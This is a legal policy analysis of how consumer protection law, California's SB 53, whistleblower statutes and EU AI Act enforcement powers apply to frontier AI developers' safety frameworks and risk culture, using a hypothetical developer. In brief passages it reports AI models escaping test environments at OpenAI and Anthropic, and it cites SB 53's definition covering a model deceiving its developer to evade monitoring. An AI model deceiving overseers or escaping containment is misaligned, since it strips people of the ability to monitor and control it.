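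### When an untrue safety promise is a deceptive practice

Consumer protection law offers a second way to enforce a published framework. US federal law and similar state statutes prohibit deceptive commercial practices. For decades, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has treated a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

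Suppose Brackwater tells customers that an independent safety committee approves every model, but the committee has not met for a year. An investigator can prove the statement false from the committee's calendar. If customers chose Brackwater partly because of that promise, the company may have broken consumer protection law, even in a state with no AI statute. By contrast, a court would probably treat "we take safety extremely seriously" as ordinary advertising talk because it is so general. Consumer protection law therefore gives companies the same incentive as SB 53 to avoid precise promises.

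Governance promises also fit this test less well than promises about products, because the FTC would have to show that they mattered to consumers. A parent may care whether a chatbot is safe for children, but few people choose a chatbot because its developer's risk officer reports to the board. SB 53 avoids this problem by banning materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so each law could cover some statements that the other doesn't.

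The FTC is now investigating this area. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Curi (2026) broke the story for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Her source said each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

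In a deception case, it makes sense to compare a company's marketing materials with its internal documents to see whether it did what it told the public. The FTC could compare a published framework with internal records in the same way, although we don't yet know whether it will treat frameworks as claims to consumers.

Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Testimony could be especially useful on governance, because a risk officer can explain under oath what happened after documents show the officer received a bad test result. The FTC may still conclude that neither company deceived anyone.

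If the FTC finds deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can seek an order, and then penalties if the company violates it. These orders can impose much more extensive governance requirements than the state AI laws do. In 2019, after accusing Facebook of violating an earlier privacy order, the FTC obtained a $5 billion penalty and a new order that required an independent privacy committee of the board and designated compliance officers. A similar order on AI safety would require one company to have the named officers and board oversight that SB 53 leaves optional.

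States can act under their own versions of the law. The Florida Attorney General, for example, has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act. The complaint makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge, and all others "upon information and belief". Although this is a common legal formula, it also reflects the basic difficulty of proving what a company did when outsiders can see only what it promised until much later.

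Private groups have also tried to use Californian law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November 2026 with three other organisations, named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so private plaintiffs can sometimes use it to seek a court order over the violation of another statute. Only the attorney general can recover civil penalties under SB 53. The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right to sue, but SB 53's chapter on frameworks contains no such statement. It is uncertain whether a court would let an advocacy group enforce a framework this way. If one did, many more parties could try to enforce a company's promises on governance.

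### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could pass a law that overrides, or pre-empts, all these state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state regulation of AI. Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general signed a letter against it. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, California's Attorney General describes both attempts and objects to a third, an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications.

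On 11 December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that supported a "minimally burdensome" federal regime instead of differing state laws. According to ML Strategies, a consulting firm, the order called on the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws through an AI Litigation Task Force. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court. New York signed its law about a week later, and Illinois followed in July. New York limited its act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help against legal challenges.

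To prepare for a federal law, the Illinois legislature also let developers comply with the state's act by following a federal standard that the state has designated, but only if that standard requires substantially equivalent independent audits. California's version applies only to incident reporting, so a developer there would still have to publish and follow its framework.

None of the main federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. If Congress overrode the state acts without replacing their framework requirements, general consumer protection law would probably still apply to what companies say about safety. But a developer could then reduce its legal risk by not publishing a framework. SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

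## Legal protection for staff who raise concerns

Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its published promises, but usually someone, often an employee, has to report the breach first. Legislators have therefore made it illegal to punish some of these employees for reporting. This protection is the only element of safety culture that they have made legally binding.

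Courts can judge retaliation much more easily than "tone from the top", because a chief executive can set a bad tone for years without doing any specific thing that a judge could examine. When a company retaliates, a particular person loses a job or a bonus on a known date, often soon after making a dated report. That person has a strong reason to sue, and a court can order the company to reinstate or compensate them.

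Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on motive. A manager who wants to get rid of an evaluator for raising concerns can cite missed deadlines, and the evaluator may have missed some. Much of the law in this area deals with what each side has to prove.

### What SB 53 gives employees

Most of SB 53's employee provisions are in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code (full text on FindLaw). The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold.

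The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 apply only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An engineer who builds the monitoring system is therefore presumably covered. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only specialists in catastrophic risk.

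SB 53 does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* that early drafts covered them, and that the bill's sponsor could not recall key details of the late changes.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

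- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers, for example by ignoring its own framework

The employee does not have to be right, but the danger they report must meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall just short, and that a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify either. Before deciding whether to speak up, few researchers could confidently estimate whether a danger meets the threshold.

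Reporting a violation is simpler than reporting a danger because it requires no estimate of harm. It is also open to more people, since California's general whistleblower law (section 1102.5 of the Labor Code) protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters mainly for reports of dangers that break no law.

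Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through permanent workplace notices or in writing every year.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and on what the company has done. They must share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses, although the text does not forbid it.

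These duties are far more precise than the EU Code's measure on risk culture. A missing monthly update, for example, is easy to prove. But an employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. As LawAI explains, someone who meets only the lower standard could report properly, lose their anonymity, and then have no claim under this section if the company fires them. SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who reported.

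In court, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Suppose Brackwater AI fires an evaluator three weeks after she files a report, and cites poor work. If the judge thinks it 60% likely that Brackwater would have fired her anyway, the company meets the ordinary civil standard but not this one, which requires a much higher probability.

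The remedies are quick by the standards of employment law, which matters because an evaluator who gets her job back within weeks may still influence the launch she was worried about. A judge can grant a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the firing would deter colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. A successful employee can also recover legal fees.

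LawAI puts the official penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the act's other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The prospect of paying damages and of managers having to explain their actions under oath probably deters companies much more.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York dropped whistleblower protections from its RAISE Act, but section 740 of its Labor Law is in some ways better for AI staff than SB 53. Section 740 covers many independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety with no minimum number of deaths. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report such dangers. Neither section 740 nor the Illinois act requires an anonymous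 channel or monthly updates.

No U.S. federal statute protects whistleblowers across the whole AI industry. Federal law protects government employees who report substantial and specific dangers, but its protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to fill this gap, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

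In June 2026, senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the defence bill the proposal's best chance of a vote. The proposal had not become law when they wrote in late August.

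The bill would cover contractors and former employees. Someone who proved retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay with interest. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but criticise it for protecting reports of danger only if the company also failed "to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. A company could hold one meeting about a worrying test and argue that the employee had no protection because it had responded.

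Neither the bill nor SB 53 covers people who test models for an outside organisation. Gitau and colleagues cite a precedent from an earlier law on corporate fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries. An evaluator at a nonprofit who saw a developer hide her results could lose a case for a similar reason.

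### The EU Directive and the AI Office's inbox

Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

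The Directive makes retaliation easier to prove than SB 53 does. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must show that it had proper grounds. Unlike under SB 53, the person does not first have to prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports about breaches of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties of general-purpose model providers began. The AI Office had opened a reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025), so for more than eight months people could report breaches without automatic protection from retaliation. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower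 Tool* explains that confidentiality was the main safeguard in that period, although existing law protected some reports about matters such as product safety and privacy.

The European Commission says its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone "professionally connected" to a provider that the AI Office supervises. Users can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. The deadline for feedback is three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim.

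The Directive protects reports of dangers only when they involve a breach. But ignoring a systemic risk can breach Article 55 of the AI Act, so an employee who believes that a company is ignoring a serious danger will usually be able to describe it as a suspected breach.

The Directive also binds companies whether or not they sign the EU Code, and a recital of the Code makes clear that Measure 8.3 does not affect duties under the Directive. Signatories can choose among the measure's examples of a healthy risk culture, but the Directive bars them from punishing a whistleblower in an EU city such as Dublin. The same ban applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

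But the Directive works through the national laws and courts of EU member states, and many of the people who build and test frontier models work in California or London. A Californian judge has no obvious reason to apply Irish employment law to a Californian contract. Staff in London are covered by a separate British law, which can protect a worker who tells their employer about a breach of another country's law. It sets stricter conditions for reports to an outside body that the British government has not designated, such as the AI Office.

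### An evaluator in San Francisco

In October 2026, an evaluator employed by Brackwater in San Francisco finds that a new model gives a novice useful help with making a pathogen. She later reads the report Brackwater sent to the AI Office. Her result is missing, and her manager tells her the test was flawed.

She is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. But leaving a result out of a European report does not by itself violate SB 53, and California's general law covers only breaches of American law. She needs another ground, and there are three possibilities:

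- Brackwater promised in its published framework to share such results with regulators, and SB 53 requires it to keep that promise.
- Brackwater told the public that the model had shown no such ability, which may be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.
- The result gives her reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger of mass casualties.

Any of these would protect a report to the California attorney general. But SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators, so California law would probably not protect her if she sent the same email to regulators in Brussels.

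She can still use the AI Office's tool, because she is professionally connected to a provider and the Commission's description does not require her to be in Europe. The tool would keep her name from Brackwater, but the company's lawyers might guess it as soon as the AI Office asked about a test that only four people knew about. If Brackwater then fired her, the Directive would give her little practical help. The AI Office might treat the firing as evidence of an unhealthy risk culture, but it could not get her job back.

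A Brackwater employee would be safer if she reported the Californian violation to the attorney general first, because Brackwater would then face SB 53's strict burden of proof if it dismissed her. Her protection would be different if she had another employer or worked in another city.

| Who she is | Protection under SB 53 | Protection under the EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwater employee, San Francisco | Yes, if she has one of the three grounds and reports to a listed recipient | Little in practice |
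| Contractor, San Francisco | Probably none, unless a court treats her as an employee | Little in practice |
| Employee of an outside testing organisation, San Francisco | None against Brackwater | Little in practice |
| Brackwater employee, Dublin | Probably none, because Irish law governs her contract | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Contractor, Dublin | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

A company's own policy can fill part of the gap. OpenAI tells its staff and contractors that they may report to any government body that enforces laws, without telling the company first, and promises not to retaliate. This seems to cover a report from San Francisco to the AI Office. But AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights unless those rights are written into them, and American technology companies typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

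### What companies have published

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblower policy, in October 2024, and replaced the three-page document with a 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the old version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight. It also found that the new policy omitted four SB 53 requirements: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, regular notice of employees' rights, and separate handling of reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all four in practice, but employees would not learn this from the policy. OpenAI does not appear to restrict its reporting channel to covered employees, which is more generous than SB 53.

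AIWI notes that Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that unpublished policies cover other misconduct. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said its policy was not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs by January 2026 either.

There is almost no public evidence about whether staff use these channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers, none of which publishes data on outcomes, so we can't tell how many reports a company receives or how many change a decision. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections,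 arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### What happened to people who spoke up

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required approval before staff spoke to federal authorities. OpenAI has said it corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

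SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. It would not have helped Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that researchers at Google DeepMind had the same problem and wanted release from their confidentiality agreements.

Devin Kim, a former engineering leader at xAI, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that his supervisor fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording fits the older law, which protects employees who report illegality. Kim lost his job in September 2025, before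 SB 53 took effect. Under SB 53, he might have argued that reporting the danger was enough to protect him, if a court accepted that he was a covered employee. xAI did not immediately comment, and the allegations remain unproven.

SB 53 would offer less help in a dispute at OpenAI. The company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues present the firing as part of a pattern, but outsiders can't tell whether her account or OpenAI's is right. SB 53 also doesn't count harm to children from a chatbot as a catastrophic risk, so she would need to show that she had reported a suspected breach of the law.

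OpenAI fired more staff in the autumn. AIWI's founder, Koch (2026), argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch is an advocate for whistleblowers, and a firing does not prove retaliation.

### Protected, but not necessarily heard

A company can comply with every employee provision in SB 53 and still launch a model that an employee has raised concerns about. It must send that employee monthly updates, but managers could use each one to say that they had considered the concern and disagreed. The quarterly reports to directors may have more effect, because a director who has read three warnings about the same model will find it hard to claim ignorance after an accident.

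Reporting to the government also has limits. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene against a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, arguing that companies improve their own channels when regulators take whistleblowers seriously. They also note that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert. In Europe, an evaluator who reports a dangerous model may wait three months for feedback, and customers may already be using the model by then.

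Employees also remain bound by most of their confidentiality duties. SB 53 does not explicitly protect people who go to a newspaper, even if the danger is imminent. The Directive protects them only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. OpenAI also counts taking company documents outside its IT systems as theft, "unless protected by law". SB 53 protects the disclosure of information but does not address how an employee may obtain or copy it. The Directive generally removes liability for obtaining it unless the act was itself a crime. The evaluator in San Francisco should therefore talk to a lawyer before she emails herself the test file. It may be safer to tell the attorney general what the file is called and where Brackwater keeps it.

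## August 2026: what the EU can enforce, and how far it reaches culture

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test those models and request changes, and the Commission can fine the providers. But these powers enforce the AI Act, not the EU Code, and the Act's article on the most advanced models does not mention culture.

### From Article 55 to a promise about culture

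The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text. Under its first paragraph, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources"
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
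- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

None of this concerns leadership, training or dissent. The duty to assess and mitigate risks comes closest, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company can hardly assess those risks well if its testers hide bad results.

Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they meet these duties. Under the original wording of Article 56, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, assess whether a code covers the Act's duties and publish their assessment. The Commission may also approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Commission and the Board judged the EU Code adequate in August 2025.

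Suppose Brackwater AI signs the Code and then does nothing to promote a healthy risk culture. It has broken its commitment under Measure 8.3 and lost part of its evidence that it complies with the Act. But it has not necessarily broken the Act, because Article 55 does not oblige signatories to follow a code. To fine Brackwater for how it manages risk, the Commission would have to show that the company breached one of the Act's own duties.

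### Does the Code give a presumption of conformity?

Commentators disagree about whether following the Code gives a company a presumption of conformity with the Act. If it did, the Commission would have to treat a signatory that follows the Code as compliant unless the Commission could show otherwise.

Article 55 does not give providers a presumption of conformity for following a code. It lets them rely on codes "to demonstrate compliance", whereas compliance with European harmonised standards "grants providers the presumption of conformity". These phrases appear in consecutive sentences, so the difference is probably deliberate. The European Commission's *Article 53*, on the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, makes the same distinction.

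One good argument on the other side is that only a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard has to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". This suggests that a signatory does not have to justify its approach from scratch, which is much of what a presumption would give it. But the signatory must still show that it actually follows the Code, and the Commission can still conclude that it has not met the Act's duties.

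If "approved" covers only codes that the Commission has approved under Article 56, a positive assessment by the AI Office and the Board would not be enough, and signatories might in theory also need to show alternative means of compliance. This has mattered little in practice, because the Commission treats the Code as a way to comply.

The presumption in Measure 8.1 may have caused some of the confusion, but it covers only that measure and does not require the Commission to find that a company complies with the Act.

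The Code's role is also temporary, because providers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard for these duties is published. If that standard leaves out risk culture, a company could gain the full presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers without making any commitment on the subject. People who care about Measure 8.3 therefore have reason to watch who writes the standard.

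Because Meta did not sign the code, it has to show that its own methods are adequate. The AI Office could ask how Meta knows that its testers report bad results, and Meta might answer that its software automatically sends every result to a separate team. That could be a better safeguard than an annual survey, and the Act allows Meta to argue that it is.

### Which powers reach the organisation

These powers are unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that none of the other nineteen jurisdictions it studied imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the EU's powers do not yet cover every model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

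Information requests reach furthest into a company. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials ask for the documents that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. Board minutes, survey results and messages between testers could all qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* includes "adherence to approved codes of practice" in what the AI Office may monitor. If the EU Code counts as approved, the office has a good reply to a company that objects that its staff survey has nothing to do with Article 55.

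Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. Either people authorised to represent the company or its lawyers reply, and the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It might do so after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Because these evaluations test only the model, they can show that it helps a novice make a pathogen, but not that an evaluator noticed this earlier and was afraid to report it.

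Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures and measures". The dialogue could cover reporting channels or the independence of testers. There is no specific fine for refusing this dialogue, but Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary".

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this clause oddly omits Article 55. For systemic risks, the Commission may request mitigation measures only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would be a very disproportionate response to poor staff survey results.

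The Code classes its measures on responsibility and culture as governance mitigations, so a signatory could hardly object to calling a new reporting channel a mitigation measure. But the evaluation would still have to come first and find a serious problem.

The same article provides a better route. During a structured dialogue, a provider may offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding. Brackwater could offer to set up an anonymous channel and appoint an outside reviewer for its testing team. If the Commission made these commitments binding, Brackwater would be legally required to keep them, even though the Code's measure on culture has no legal force. The American order against Facebook similarly required one company to set up a privacy committee. But Brackwater has to offer the commitments first, and it has little reason to do so unless it fears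 a worse outcome.

Article 94 gives providers procedural rights from the EU's general law on market surveillance, such as the right to know the grounds for a decision and, normally, to comment before the authority makes it. An evaluator whose evidence conflicts with her employer's account has no equivalent right to be heard.

### What a fine can punish

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For Brackwater, with $600 million in revenue, the maximum is about $18 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

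The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- fails to comply with an information request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to comply with a measure the Commission requested
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation

Neither a poor culture nor a breach of the Code is on the list, but culture may affect whether an infringement counts as negligent. If testers warned their managers about a danger and the managers ignored them, the company will find it hard to claim that nobody could have known about it.

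Culture may also affect the size of a fine for another infringement. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments "made in relevant codes of practice", along with the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Article 101 does not say whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. The more natural reading is that a company deserves some credit for signing a code and following it. A signatory that promised a healthy risk culture and then punished people who objected to launches should not get that credit, and the Commission could argue that the broken promise makes the infringement worse.

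The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, so the Commission has to expect judges to examine its reasoning closely. This may discourage it from basing a fine on a judgement about a provider's attitudes.

### Documents but not interviews

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the procedural rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers to evaluate and fine took effect.

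The rules let officials request a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Officials may also require a company to switch off logging that would record their activity.

None of the regulation's fifteen articles provides for interviews with staff or inspections of offices. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest online platforms and interview people who consent. An AI Office official therefore cannot require Brackwater's evaluator to explain why she never reported what she found, though the official may be able to use a model exactly as she does.

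The rules don't stop officials from talking to employees who come forward, and officials can send them follow-up questions through the whistleblower tool. But employees who are afraid to speak up inside a company may also be afraid to contact a regulator, so they may be least likely to come forward at the companies with the worst culture.

The rules on access to the Commission's file could make this harder. Once the Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings, the company can see the documents mentioned in them, with confidential information removed. A small number of the company's outside lawyers and experts may normally see the whole unredacted file, but must not share it with the company. People who voluntarily supply documents in proceedings "agree that access to those documents" may be granted on these terms.

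In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would probably harm whoever submitted it too much. EU whistleblower law also protects the identity of people who report breaches. Still, an evaluator considering sending the AI Office an email chain that only four people received would want to know in advance how the Commission will apply the exception.

The company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. A staff survey from 2026 could therefore still be useful evidence in the 2030s.

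### A bad survey and no incident

Brackwater has signed the Code and sells its models in Europe. In its staff survey, as before, 60 of the 90 people with a concern about systemic risk had not raised it. Many write in the comments that people who delay launches do not get promoted. The board reads the results and does nothing. Brackwater runs all its planned tests, and nobody has been harmed.

The AI Office must first learn about the survey. Brackwater does not have to volunteer the results, so the office would need to ask about them or an employee would have to report them. Suppose an employee does. The office sends an information request under Article 91, explaining that it wants to know whether Brackwater's risk assessments include everything its staff have noticed. Brackwater would probably have to hand over the survey and the board minutes.

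The office now has good evidence of an unhealthy risk culture. It may conclude that Brackwater has broken Measure 8.3, although the company could reply that it ran a survey, which is one of the Code's examples. But a breach of Measure 8.3 is not enough for a fine. The Commission has to connect the survey to a breach of Article 55, for instance by showing that Brackwater failed to assess a particular risk because someone kept quiet about it.

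Enforcement would stall here. The survey is anonymous, so officials do not know who the 60 people are, and they have no power to make any of them talk. Some of the concerns may have been trivial or mistaken. The office could test Brackwater's models for dangers the company missed. If it found one, it could act on that danger without proving anything about the culture. Otherwise, it would have no infringement and no basis for requesting mitigation measures.

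The Commission could argue that a risk assessment is itself inadequate if two thirds of the staff with concerns keep them to themselves. This is a reasonable reading of the duty to assess risks "including their sources".

But the Commission would be asking judges to uphold a fine for a risk that nobody has identified, under an article that does not mention staff.

The most likely outcome is a series of meetings. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. At such a meeting, Brackwater might well agree to open a better reporting channel, but it could change its mind a year later.

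Brackwater could still be fined for hiding the problem. If the AI Office asked for the results of every team that tests for dangerous abilities, and the company sent only the flattering average of 85%, its answer would be incomplete and probably misleading. That is a ground for a fine whether or not the culture is healthy. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a company can also be fined just for refusing an information request. It is therefore much easier to fine Brackwater for misdescribing its culture than for having a bad one.

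### The same survey after a serious incident

Six months later, criminals use Brackwater's newest model to break into a European power company and destroy equipment. Brackwater had concluded in its risk assessment that the model could not help with such an attack. But messages from before the launch show that two testers had seen it break into a simulated power grid, and that one told the other that reporting this was not worth her job.

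| Step | Survey alone | Survey and incident |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | The AI Office has to ask, or an employee has to come forward | Brackwater must report the incident, within two days under the Code if it affects critical infrastructure |
| Demanding documents | Possible, but Brackwater may dispute their relevance | Much easier to justify, including for the testers' messages |
| Testing the model | Reveals nothing about the staff | Can confirm the danger that the assessment missed |
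| Requesting changes | No clear basis | Mitigation measures if the test raises serious concern, or binding commitments |
| Imposing a fine | No proven infringement | Possible for an inadequate risk assessment, with the survey as evidence of negligence |

The same survey now helps to answer the legal question of whether Brackwater was negligent. Brackwater will say that its managers did not know about the simulated attack. The Commission can reply that the managers' ignorance was negligent, because they knew staff were keeping concerns to themselves and did nothing about it. Under the Code, Brackwater must also review its Framework after a serious incident and explain any failure to follow it.

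An accident at a company with an unhealthy culture is not always the result of that culture, so the case depends heavily on those messages. If the testers had only talked over lunch, officials would have the survey and the damage but nothing to connect them. And if nobody at Brackwater had noticed the danger, perhaps because the tests were too easy, fear of speaking up would have made no difference.

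### Models still in the laboratory

Much of what matters for culture happens before a model reaches customers, when staff argue about whether a test is good enough or a launch should wait. It is unclear how far the Act covers this period, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

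The question of what the EU can enforce became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers such escapes. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

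A company could argue that a model under test is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, so Article 55 does not apply. The Commission could point out that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from "the development" of models, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

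Both arguments have some force. The case for the exemption is weakest for a model that customers already use, even if the company is still testing it, and strongest for a prototype that the company never releases. A compromise would be to hold a provider responsible, once it releases a model, for having assessed the risks that arose during development. On this reading, the AI Office could examine how a company treated warnings before a launch, but might have to wait until the launch to do so.

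### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in July that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had recommended a safety unit of 100. If 15 providers fall under the safety chapter, the top of the chairs' estimate, the unit would have between two and three people per provider, and they also have to test models.

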